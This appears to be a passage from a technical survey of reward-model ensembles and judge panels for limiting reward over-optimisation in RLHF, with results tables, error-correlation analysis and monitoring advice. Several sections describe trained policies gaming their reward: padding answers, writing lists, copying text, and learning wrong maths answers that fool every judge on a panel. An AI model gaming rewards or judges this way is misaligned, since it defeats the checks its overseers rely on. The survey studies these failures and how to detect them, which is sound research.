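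The results held when the team raised the label noise to 35% and when they extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. However, they chose each method's KL coefficient by its final gold reward, which a developer without a gold model could not do. They also estimated the KL divergence in PPO as half the average squared log ratio. This estimate is accurate only while the policy stays close to the starting model, so their KL values are hard to compare with those in other papers.

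Coste and colleagues tried several values of λ and found that most reasonable ones worked well, so they suggest that tuning may be unnecessary. It might still be needed if the ensemble members are more diverse. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the combined score by only 0.04 when the variance of the members' scores is 0.1, but by 0.8 when the variance is 2.

An ensemble also reduces the risk of choosing a bad reward model. Some of the single models over-optimised, and their validation losses did not predict which ones would. The model with the highest loss was among those that did not over-optimise.

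The sample answers show a limit of this kind of evaluation, since a higher gold reward evidently didn't mean that the answers were accurate. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated many times that it was a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty gave more varied answers, and the paper describes such results as strong. But they placed the airport 43 miles from the city and 70 miles east of it, when it is about 14 miles south.

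### Human preferences and more diverse members

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human comparisons, so any systematic bias in people's judgements can affect every ensemble member. They also compared finetune ensembles with pretrain ensembles, again using five members. The policies were a T5 model with 770 million parameters for the Reddit summaries and a small PaLM 2 model for the helpfulness conversations.

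The main evaluator was a larger reward model, T5-XXL. The next table shows how often it scored the selected response higher than one from the starting policy. Each selected summary was the best of 64 samples, and each selected conversational response was the best of 32.

| Scores combined by | Summaries, base members | Summaries, large members | Summaries, XL members | Conversations, XL members |
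|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 84.7% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretrain ensemble, median | 71.5% | 84.6% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Pretrain ensemble, minimum | 72.7% | 84.1% | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% | 77.9% |

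The cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean on summaries when the ensemble members were smallest, but the mean did best everywhere else. For summaries, how the members were made to differ mattered more than the rule. At XL size, a pretrain ensemble with even its worst rule beat a finetune ensemble with the mean. But in conversations, the finetune ensemble with the mean beat the pretrain ensemble with any of the other three rules.

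Increasing the size of the reward model helped about as much as building an ensemble. A single XL model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 85.3% on summaries, almost the same as five separately pretrained large models with 3.9 billion parameters in total. An ensemble of XL models did better than either, but for developers with a fixed budget, a single larger reward model may be the simpler choice, at least for best-of-64.

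T5-XXL was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble members, so it may share their errors. The team therefore also used a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not seen those comparisons. It judged each pair of XL results in both orders, with the verdict decided by majority vote over repeated samples. It also rated results from single reward models significantly worse than those from ensembles on both tasks. Its ratings were significantly higher for pretrain ensembles on summaries, but did not differ significantly between types of ensemble on conversations.

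For reinforcement learning, the team trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each KL coefficient. The table shows T5-XXL's average score for Reddit summaries when the ensemble's scores are combined by taking their mean.

| Reward used in training | KL coefficient 0.1 | KL coefficient 0.03 | KL coefficient 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: single | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Base: finetune ensemble | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
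| Base: pretrain ensemble | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Large: single | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Large: finetune ensemble | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Large: pretrain ensemble | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| XL: single | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| XL: finetune ensemble | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| XL: pretrain ensemble | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the policy stayed close to its starting point and the ensembles added little at the two smaller sizes. Their advantage grew as the penalty weakened. With large members, lowering the coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced quality for a single model and for the finetune ensemble, but quality kept improving for the pretrain ensemble. With base members, quality fell for all three, so even the pretrain ensemble did not eliminate over-optimisation.

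The combining rule affected scores less than the type of ensemble did, and no rule was consistently best. For XL pretrain ensembles at a coefficient of 0.01, the median scored 2.43, the mean minus the standard deviation 2.40 and the mean 2.37. For finetune ensembles, the mean scored highest at 2.36, and the median scored 2.21. The published reinforcement-learning results omit the minimum, which the team found inferior overall. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more over-optimisation than evaluation with T5-XXL, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point, so T5-XXL's scores are probably too favourable.

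### Why the two studies rank the rules differently

The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the depth of optimisation probably explains much of the disagreement over best-of-n. Choosing the best of 64 responses gives at most 3.2 nats, compared with 8.4 nats for 12,500. The mean over-optimised only in the deeper search, and only with noisy labels. The deeper search's result with clean labels is closer to what Eisenstein and colleagues found.

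Random label noise is also harsher than ordinary human disagreement, because it flips clear cases as often as close ones, while people disagree mostly about responses of similar quality. In the 2023 experiments, the noisy labels made the ensemble members disagree much more from the start of PPO training, so a rule that penalises disagreement had more disagreement to act on.

Member size may have contributed, because the main results from Coste and colleagues used members with 44 million parameters, a fifth the size of the smallest T5 members. In the T5 results, the cautious rules also lost their lead on summaries as the members grew. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the variance penalty still beat the mean in PPO by 7 percentage points with 1.3 billion parameters and noisy labels.

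Using the minimum can sacrifice more performance when ensemble members are more diverse. For summaries, the four rules' win rates ranged only from 86.7% to 87.3% among XL finetune ensembles. Among the more diverse XL pretrain ensembles, they ranged from 88.3% to 90.0%, and the minimum had the lowest win rate. When members differ because each has learned something useful, the mean keeps information that the minimum discards.

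Short training runs can make an ensemble look more robust than it is, because a policy that stops early may not yet have found the errors it could exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence, while the earlier study mostly based its results on a single run of 3,000 steps. This difference may be one reason why Eisenstein and colleagues were more pessimistic about ensembles. However, the earlier study's ensembles remained stable in a 10,000-step check, which is evidence that training length was not the only reason.

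The evaluators also differ in how they relate to the training labels. In the 2023 experiments, the gold model both generated the labels and scored the results, so the labels were correct by definition, except for the random flips. Every ensemble member can learn the same bias from human labels, and an independent judge such as PaLM 2 may then score the policy lower for it. No aggregation rule can correct a bias that all members share, and the synthetic experiments could not have revealed one.

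### Pessimism without an ensemble of reward models

Some newer methods make the policy or a single reward model conservative, so that training doesn't require running several reward models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* uses an ensemble of DPO policies, each a LoRA adapter trained on its own share of the comparisons. The method, PEPO, scores each response by the lowest of the policies' implicit rewards.

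The starting model's probabilities then cancel out in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The final probability of a response is proportional to the lowest probability any of the policies gives it, apart from a correction that centres each policy's implicit rewards for the prompt.

For example, suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. If we ignore the correction, the lower probabilities for the three responses are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Rescaling these to sum to one gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the combined policy is most likely to produce the second response, which is fairly likely under both policies.

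Calculating the rescaling directly is infeasible for whole responses because there are too many of them. PEPO can instead draw a response from one of the policies and accept it with probability equal to the lowest value across the policies divided by the sampled policy's value. In the example, it would accept half of the draws from the first policy. If the policies have little in common, it rejects almost every draw. A faster approximation takes the minimum for each next token and rescales over the vocabulary. Both methods still need every policy in the ensemble to generate each response.

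The team trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. In their main experiments, ordinary DPO's win rate over the starting model rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's win rate with two or three policies rose and then levelled off. Using more policies made some models worse. At each method's best epoch, PEPO beat the starting Llama model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other cautious versions of DPO. The over-optimisation came from repeated training on a fixed set of comparisons, so the experiments don't show how PEPO would compare with a reward-model ensemble during reinforcement learning.

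Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make a single reward model cautious. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and continues to train it on a loss with two parts:

(score of the best-of-n response − score of a reference response) + c × loss on the comparisons

Training uses the reward model to select the best-of-n response, then lowers that response's score relative to the reference. The second part, with c = 10 in the experiments, prevents training from lowering scores that the comparisons support, so it mainly lowers high scores that have little support in the data. No separately trained adversary is needed to search for overrated responses, because best-of-n already finds the responses that the current reward model rates highest.

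PET was tested on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model compared the resulting summaries with ones written by people.

| Reward model | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
| After PET | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a very poor policy, while the PET version produced a good policy that had moved far from its starting point. A large KL divergence therefore does not always mean over-optimisation. But PET without the penalty was only 0.6 percentage points better than the ordinary model with the penalty, so the main benefit in this comparison was robustness rather than higher quality.

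In best-of-n, PET raised the win rate from 28.4% to 38.2% with 16 samples, but only from 34.2% to 36.8% with 128. Selection with the ordinary model had not started to over-optimise at 128 samples, so this part of the experiment barely tested whether PET prevents over-optimisation. Xu and colleagues also did not compare PET with an ensemble. PET avoids the need to train several reward models, which *From Curiosity to Caution* gives as its reason for using a single model, but without an ensemble there is no disagreement between members to monitor during training.

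Caution in one stage of training may increase reward hacking in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied models trained first on a fixed set of preferences and then with reinforcement learning. Three Qwen3 reward models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on resampled data, supplied both the reward and the measure of uncertainty. Keeping the policy closer to its starting model in the first stage made reward hacking worse in the second. Developers who plan to continue training should therefore test the whole sequence.

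### Tests with GRPO, judge panels and newer models

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with GRPO, using language models as judges to grade each answer against written criteria. They compared single judges with pairs. The table shows results on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations.

| Judges used in training | HealthBench score |
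|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean, disputed responses dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence, disputed responses dropped | 0.364 |

Averaging the two judges' scores gave a worse result than using the better judge alone. This conflicts less with the earlier studies than it seems to, because they compared ensembles with the average single reward model rather than the best one. The reward models in those ensembles were also about equally accurate, whereas these judges were not equally useful. Still, averaging the Gemini and DeepSeek scores gave a result slightly below even 0.317, the average of their separate results.

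Confidence weighting gives each judge a weight of 1/(1 + V), where V is the variance of the judge's probability distribution over ratings from 1 to 5. A judge that is certain of a 4 gets a weight of 1. A judge split evenly between 1 and 5 has an average rating of 3 and a variance of 4, so it gets a weight of 0.2. The combined rating of these two judges is 3.83, compared with a plain mean of 3.5.

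An alternative to the minimum or a variance penalty is to drop responses on which the judges' ratings differ by more than a threshold. The method replaces a disputed response's reward with the mean reward of the undisputed responses in its group, so its advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. The minimum would instead give the response a low reward and teach the policy to avoid it, even if the harsher judge was wrong. But dropping also keeps bad responses from being penalised, and Liu and colleagues warn that it could discard cases in which one judge correctly notices a safety problem.

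The size of the benefit is uncertain. On a subset of HealthBench, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 without dropping any responses, 0.330 with a threshold of 0.30 and 0.273 with a threshold of 0.35. The 0.35 threshold dropped only 2% of responses, so the lower score suggests that chance differences between training runs are large. The confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between runs. The team also chose the 0.30 threshold using prompts from the benchmark used for the final results.

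The science experiments used five training seeds and separate prompts for choosing the threshold. The best pair of judges scored 41.2% on the GPQA Diamond benchmark, against 40.6% for the best single judge, a difference that was not statistically significant. The medical result is therefore promising but needs repeating with several seeds.

Afrin and Shihab tested several rules for combining five judges' scores in best-of-32 selection. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and at least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. The minimum, the variance-penalised score and a mean weighted by the covariance of the judges' errors each selected a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems. The plain mean selected one for 10.0%, a difference of one problem, and the best single judge for 7.5%.

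None of the rules was reliably better than the mean. Using all five judges was 2.8 percentage points better than using one at random (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8), and the winning scores overstated quality less. But all the rules missed most of the available correct answers, so better judges would have helped far more than a better rule.

Newer studies still find that ensembles beat a typical single reward model, but not that they beat the best judge on a panel. The differences between combination rules are still small in light best-of-n. The mean is still risky under longer optimisation, as *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* showed when accuracy eventually fell. None of these newer studies compares the mean, the median, the minimum and a variance penalty in GRPO, or repeats the comparison of pretrain and finetune ensembles on current models.

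For best-of-n with up to about 100 candidates, the mean score of comparable members is a reasonable default. For long training runs with small reward models or noisy labels, the evidence favours a variance penalty or the minimum, together with a small KL penalty. If one judge on a panel is clearly better than the rest, the developer should test that judge alone before averaging its scores with theirs.

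## Errors that all members share

If every member of an ensemble overrates the same response, the combined score is too high under any aggregation rule, and the members' agreement makes the score look trustworthy. Ensembles reduced over-optimisation in most of the experiments described so far, but the policies trained on them still learned some ways to raise the score without improving the responses.

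### Reward hacks that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways their trained policies had moved far from both the starting policy and the preference data. They then compared a policy trained on the mean score of a pretrain ensemble with policies each trained on a single member of that ensemble.

The policy for helpful conversation learned to write lists, which made up about 8% of the responses in the preference data but roughly 50% of the policy's responses after training. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the original post. The policy trained for factual accuracy came to write short, vague article summaries that often left out numbers.

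The summaries' length and copying exaggerated slight preferences in the training data. The lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. They are also the least clearly shared habit, since only three of the five members produced as many lists as the ensemble did. When the scores were averaged, three members were apparently enough to make the policy produce lists. A minimum or a low quantile might have limited this, but the published comparison covers only the mean.

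The vague article summaries are a different kind of failure. The reward models may have correctly scored them as factually consistent, since a summary that makes few claims has little room for error. The mistake was to reward consistency alone. Ensembles brought only small gains on this task, and pretrain ensembles did hardly better than finetune ensembles, probably because every member led the policy to the same simple strategy.

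Judges that use the same written grading criteria can also share errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges that followed a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. The rubric left out important kinds of failure, so adding more judges with the same rubric would not have helped.

### Where shared errors come from

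Members trained on the same comparisons learn from the same biased labels, even if they were pretrained separately. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred responses in preference datasets, so reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

Reward models share some biases but not others. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, three of them from the same Skywork series. On school maths problems, an older model gave higher scores to long answers, while several newer ones gave them lower scores, sometimes enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had selected their training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. But all five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly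 than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Averaging an old and a new model might therefore cancel some of the length bias, but not the bias towards confidence.

Members can also make the same error by extending a pattern beyond their training data. Suppose longer answers tended to be better among training pairs of up to 200 words, and five members learned to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per 100 words. The next table shows their combined scores for a 100-word answer and the same answer padded to 600 words.

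| Rule | 100 words | 600 words |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 4.80 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.86 | 5.15 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.99 | 5.64 |

The members' scores are six times as spread out for the padded answer, but the members disagree only about how much better it is, and every combining rule rewards the padding. The variance penalty grows with the square of the length, but it would not stop the policy from padding until 5,000 words.

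Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation for the reward hacks that ensembles don't prevent. They cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a model's prediction is close to flipping, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can push a policy into regions where all the members are confident because they share the same flaw.

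*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) reports an early example, in which an ensemble trained to recognise handwritten digits was tested on letters. The members disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit, but they agreed most about "I", which resembles a 1. An unfamiliar input can therefore escape detection if it has the features that the members rely on. Similarly, a padded answer can escape detection if the members have learned to reward length.

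An ensemble's calculation does not measure how far a response is from the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of models that approximate engineering simulations, points out that disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs only if the members happen to respond to them differently. Highly correlated members can make similar predictions that are all wrong.

### How many independent members an ensemble is worth

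The correlation between the members' errors determines how much averaging helps. Suppose each of J members makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors has J terms of σ², one per member, and J(J − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of members. Dividing the total by J² gives the variance of the mean error:

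[Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/J. An ensemble with correlated errors therefore averages out as much error as a smaller ensemble with independent errors, whose size is

effective number of members = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1960s to account for similar answers among people in the same household or neighbourhood. With five members and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1.67 and the variance of the mean error is 0.6σ². Adding more members at the same correlation cannot bring the variance below 0.5σ², because the shared part of the error, ρσ², does not average out.

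| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 5 members | Effective number, 20 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.33 |

Errors are highly correlated even between models from different developers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people was taken as the correct answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more such judges could not raise that number above about 2.6, and five judges are enough to reach 90% of it for all nine.

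All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was correct only 90.9% of the time. Some of the sentences are ambiguous enough to divide people, so a few of these errors may be defensible readings. But differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even when given the correct answers.

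*SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judge configurations for labelling e-commerce data were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At those correlations, five members from one family would be equivalent to 1.6 independent members, and five from different families to only 2.1.

Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. But they measured errors against the scores of another reward model, whose mistakes look like errors shared by all four. The true figure may therefore be somewhat higher.

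These effective numbers describe typical errors, and an average correlation doesn't determine how often all members fail at once. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 proof of this by Josef Chen. Suppose two ensembles each have three members, and every member fails on half of the responses. In the first ensemble, either no member fails or exactly two do. In the second, either exactly one member fails or all three do. Each ensemble therefore has four possible combinations of failures, which we take to be equally likely. Any two members' errors are uncorrelated in both ensembles, so the formula gives an effective number of three for each. But all three members fail together on a quarter of the responses in the second ensemble and never in the first.

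### Why disagreement misses shared errors

To separate shared errors from individual ones, write member j's error on a response as c + uⱼ, where every member makes the error c and only member j makes the error uⱼ. If these parts are independent, averaging J members reduces the variance of the individual part to Var(u)/J but leaves c unchanged. Comparing the members does the opposite, because c cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. Afrin and Shihab derive both quantities:

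- variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- expected disagreement (the variance between the members' scores) = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Suppose two ensembles each have five equally accurate members. In one, most of the error is shared. In the other, none is.

| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of one member's error | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
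| Only individual errors | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

The last two columns always add up to the variance of one member's error. Among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one with more disagreement therefore has the more accurate mean. Unusual disagreement about a particular response is still a useful warning, because at least one member must be wrong about it. But agreement is not evidence that the members share no error.

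More sophisticated analysis of the scores cannot reveal an error that all members share. Suppose all five members score a long answer at 3 and a short one at 1. Those scores may be correct, or both answers may be worth 2, with every member overrating the long one by a point and underrating the short one by a point. The scores are identical in both cases, so anything a developer could calculate from them is identical too.

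Afrin and Shihab prove that, for any pattern of shared error that averages zero over the responses to a prompt, a different assignment of true quality would produce exactly the same scores. Detecting shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human labels, or an assumption about what form the errors take. High correlation between the members' scores isn't enough to show shared error, because accurate members also agree with one another.

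### How selection magnifies the remaining error

Because of the winner's curse, the variance that remains after averaging matters more in best-of-n than it would for a response chosen at random. Afrin and Shihab bound the effect for K candidates. They assume that the mean error on each candidate averages zero and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. If z is the largest of the K errors, the proof has three steps:

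1. For any positive number t, Jensen's inequality gives E[z] ≤ (1/t) log E[e^(tz)].
2. The term e^(tz) is at most the sum of the corresponding terms for all K candidates. Each of these has an expected value of at most e^(t²v/2), so E[z] ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2.
3. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), which gives E[z] ≤ √(2v log K).

The selected response's error cannot be larger than the largest error among the candidates, so on average its score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K), apart from any constant that the members add to every response to the prompt. The next table gives the bound for 64 candidates, where log K is 4.16.

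| Ensemble | Variance of the mean error, v | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One member | σ² | 2.88σ |
| Five members, correlation 0 | 0.2σ² | 1.29σ |
| Five members, correlation 0.25 | 0.4σ² | 1.82σ |
| Five members, correlation 0.5 | 0.6σ² | 2.23σ |
| Unlimited members, correlation 0.5 | 0.5σ² | 2.04σ |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from five members to an unlimited number lowers the bound only from 2.23σ to 2.04σ. Reducing the correlation to 0.25 with the same five members lowers it to 1.82σ. A developer with a fixed budget therefore usually gains more by making the members differ than by adding similar ones. Squaring the number of candidates, from 64 to 4,096, multiplies the bound by only 1.41.

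For independent normal errors, the largest of 64 is on average about a fifth below the bound. The selected response's error is smaller still, because genuine quality also helps a response to win.

The expected loss of quality, compared with choosing the best of the K candidates, is at most twice the bound on overstatement. This second bound is very loose; in Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors, the actual loss never exceeded 12% of it.

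Ensembles also appear to reduce overstatement more than they improve the choice of response. With real reward models and 32 candidates, going from one member to four cut the overstatement by 33% for one generator and 46% for another, but cut the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. These figures compare only one panel of each size, so they partly reflect which models were in each panel.

The theory fits best-of-n better than reinforcement learning. Each new candidate can depend on earlier scores, but the mean error must still average zero given everything that came before. A policy that has learned to write padded lists breaks this condition because the members overrate most of what it writes.

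### What more members converge to

The convergence theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, cited earlier as an argument for averaging, also shows the limits of a larger ensemble. Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat the members as independent draws from a distribution of possible reward models, such as those trained with different seeds. Let r̄ be the average reward over that whole distribution. As the number of members n grows, the true reward of the best policy for their mean score approaches the true reward of the best policy for r̄, at a rate of 1/√n. But r̄ equals the true reward only if the members' errors average out.

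The errors that remain in r̄ depend on what varies between the draws. If only the fine-tuning seed varies, r̄ keeps any error from the shared pretrained model. If the pretraining seed varies too, some of those errors average out, but errors in the preference labels remain. A finetune ensemble and a pretrain ensemble could therefore produce different policies even with unlimited members, and both policies could be suboptimal.

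The theorem also doesn't guarantee that five members are enough. The gap between the two policies' true rewards is at most a constant times the typical difference between the two reward functions. In the worst case, the constant is e^(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute reward and β is the KL coefficient. With M = 1, this is about 7 when β is 1 and about 5 billion when β is 0.1. The proof assumes bounded rewards and a policy that optimises its objective perfectly. The paper reports no experiments on ensembles.

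The same paper shows that the harm from a reward error grows exponentially with the error's size and with 1/β, so errors that averaging does not reduce are especially damaging. Suppose β is 0.1 and one of five members overrates a response by 0.5. The mean rises by 0.1, which makes the response 2.7 times as likely relative to other responses. If all five members overrate it by 0.5, it becomes 148 times as likely.

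### Four evaluators from different families

The four-evaluator test in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, described earlier, suggests that members from different families can share errors too. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the log-probabilities that Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models gave to a solution being correct. The reward was smoother than with the Qwen model alone, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy trained with the single evaluator had learned to repeat its final answer and to add empty phrases asserting that the answer was the only logical conclusion, and the policy trained with all four found similar templates that most of them accepted.

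Averaging log-probabilities is more cautious than averaging the probabilities themselves. If three evaluators give a solution a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is about 75%, but the average log-probability is equivalent to only 31%. A solution that all four rate at 90% gets a much higher reward. One confident rejection would have sharply reduced the policy's reward, which suggests that few of its wrong solutions received one by the end of training. This is an inference, because the paper does not report the evaluators' separate scores.

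### Whether a minimum or a quantile does better

A cautious rule can block an overestimate only if enough members do not share it. Suppose a response's true score is 0, but some of the five members give it 4 while the rest score it correctly.

| Members that overrate it | Mean | Median | 25% quantile | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
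| 3 | 2.4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The minimum works as long as one member scores the response correctly. But if an error raises all five members' scores by the same amount, every rule in this table raises the combined score by that amount too. A stronger penalty for spread makes no difference, because a shared error adds no spread.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested the minimum against a policy that had learned to fool a judge. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school maths problems without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. It then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones and trained on those judgements. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed flat.

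Zhou then gave the same answers to a Llama judge and a Gemma judge. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three training runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three must accept | 44% | 55% |

The policy had trained only against the Qwen judge, but the other two judges also came to accept more of its wrong answers. After training, requiring all three to accept an answer was barely stricter than using Llama alone. Correlation between the judges explains only part of this, because even if each had accepted wrong answers independently at its own rate, 47% would still have passed all three.

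Training directly on the minimum score made the problem worse, because the policy learned to write wrong answers that satisfied all three judges. Averaged over three runs, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge, which played no part in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou also proves that no quantile avoids this if all the judges respond to the same signal. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, then so is any rule for combining their votes in which an extra vote to accept never changes the result from accept to reject. The minimum, the median and every other quantile are rules of this kind.

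One member that checks answers differently can change the result. When Zhou required the Qwen judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems. A panel that included this judge and required unanimity could not accept more than that, however many wrong answers the other members accepted. But a mean or a 25% quantile could still accept wrong answers that only this judge rejects. The minimum is therefore most useful when one member is strict and reliable. This particular check requires a judge that can solve the problem and answers that are easy to compare.

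Members can also all score an answer too low, and taking the minimum makes that error worse. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Llama and Qwen policies to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer the judges accepted earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. To stop the policies from guessing, the researchers made the judges so strict that they accepted only about a third of the untrained policies' answers.

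Judges from four developers rejected many of the same correct answers, especially about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. On a set of well-known facts, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it between 76% and 88% of the time. The policies learned to avoid the whole category, and using a majority vote of five judges as the reward did essentially nothing to prevent this. With the five-judge panel, the Qwen policy refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it had known before training, compared with 82% with a single Qwen judge. The Llama policy refused 95% with the panel and 98% with the single judge.

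Requiring all five judges to accept an answer, with each judge's threshold unchanged, would have rejected at least as many correct answers as the majority vote did. A more lenient rule could have accepted some of the correct answers that the majority vote rejected, but only those that at least one judge accepted.

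## Checking whether the ensemble is protecting the policy

Training optimises the combined score, so the score rises whether or not the responses improve. To judge a run, a developer needs measurements that training doesn't directly optimise, each with a baseline from the starting policy.

### Testing the ensemble before the run

Some disagreement between members is normal, even without policy training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads trained on the same data on one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their scores for RewardBench responses differed by more than constant offsets could explain, though no policy training was involved. A high spread in scores is therefore a warning only if it is clearly above the spread on the starting policy's responses.

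The developer should also check that the spread is larger when the ensemble is wrong. *RewardUQ* counts confident mistakes on held-out comparisons. A mistake is confident if the ensemble prefers the wrong response and the score intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Suppose an ensemble gets 700 of 1,000 comparisons right, 420 of them confidently, and 300 wrong, 30 of them confidently. The rate of confident mistakes is 3%. Its spread is informative, because 60% of its right judgements are confident, compared with 10% of its wrong ones. The developer needs this comparison as well as the rate of confident mistakes, because widening every interval would reduce that rate without making the spread more informative.

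Good results on ordinary comparisons may not carry over to an optimised policy, so the test is worth repeating partway through the run, on a few hundred labelled comparisons between the current policy's responses.

### What to record during the run

At regular intervals, the developer can sample responses from the current policy to a fixed set of prompts and record six things:

1. **The combined score**, as a gain over the starting policy on the same prompts.
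2. **Each member's score**, also as a gain, which cancels the prompt offsets. If five members' gains are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 3.0, the mean gain is 1.0, but one member supplies 60% of it.
3. **The spread** between the members' scores, after putting them on one scale. The share of responses above the starting policy's 95th percentile is useful too, because an average can hide a few extreme cases.
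4. **The KL divergence** from the starting model.
5. **A held-out evaluator's score**, from a judge that plays no part in the reward.
6. **Simple statistics of the output**, such as length, the share of responses with lists, and the amount of text copied from the prompt. The preferred and rejected responses in the preference data provide a normal range.

The last of these takes little computation. Eisenstein and colleagues detected lists with a regular expression (a text-search pattern) and measured the loss of detail in article summaries by the fraction of tokens that were numbers. These counts exposed the reward hacks described in the previous section.

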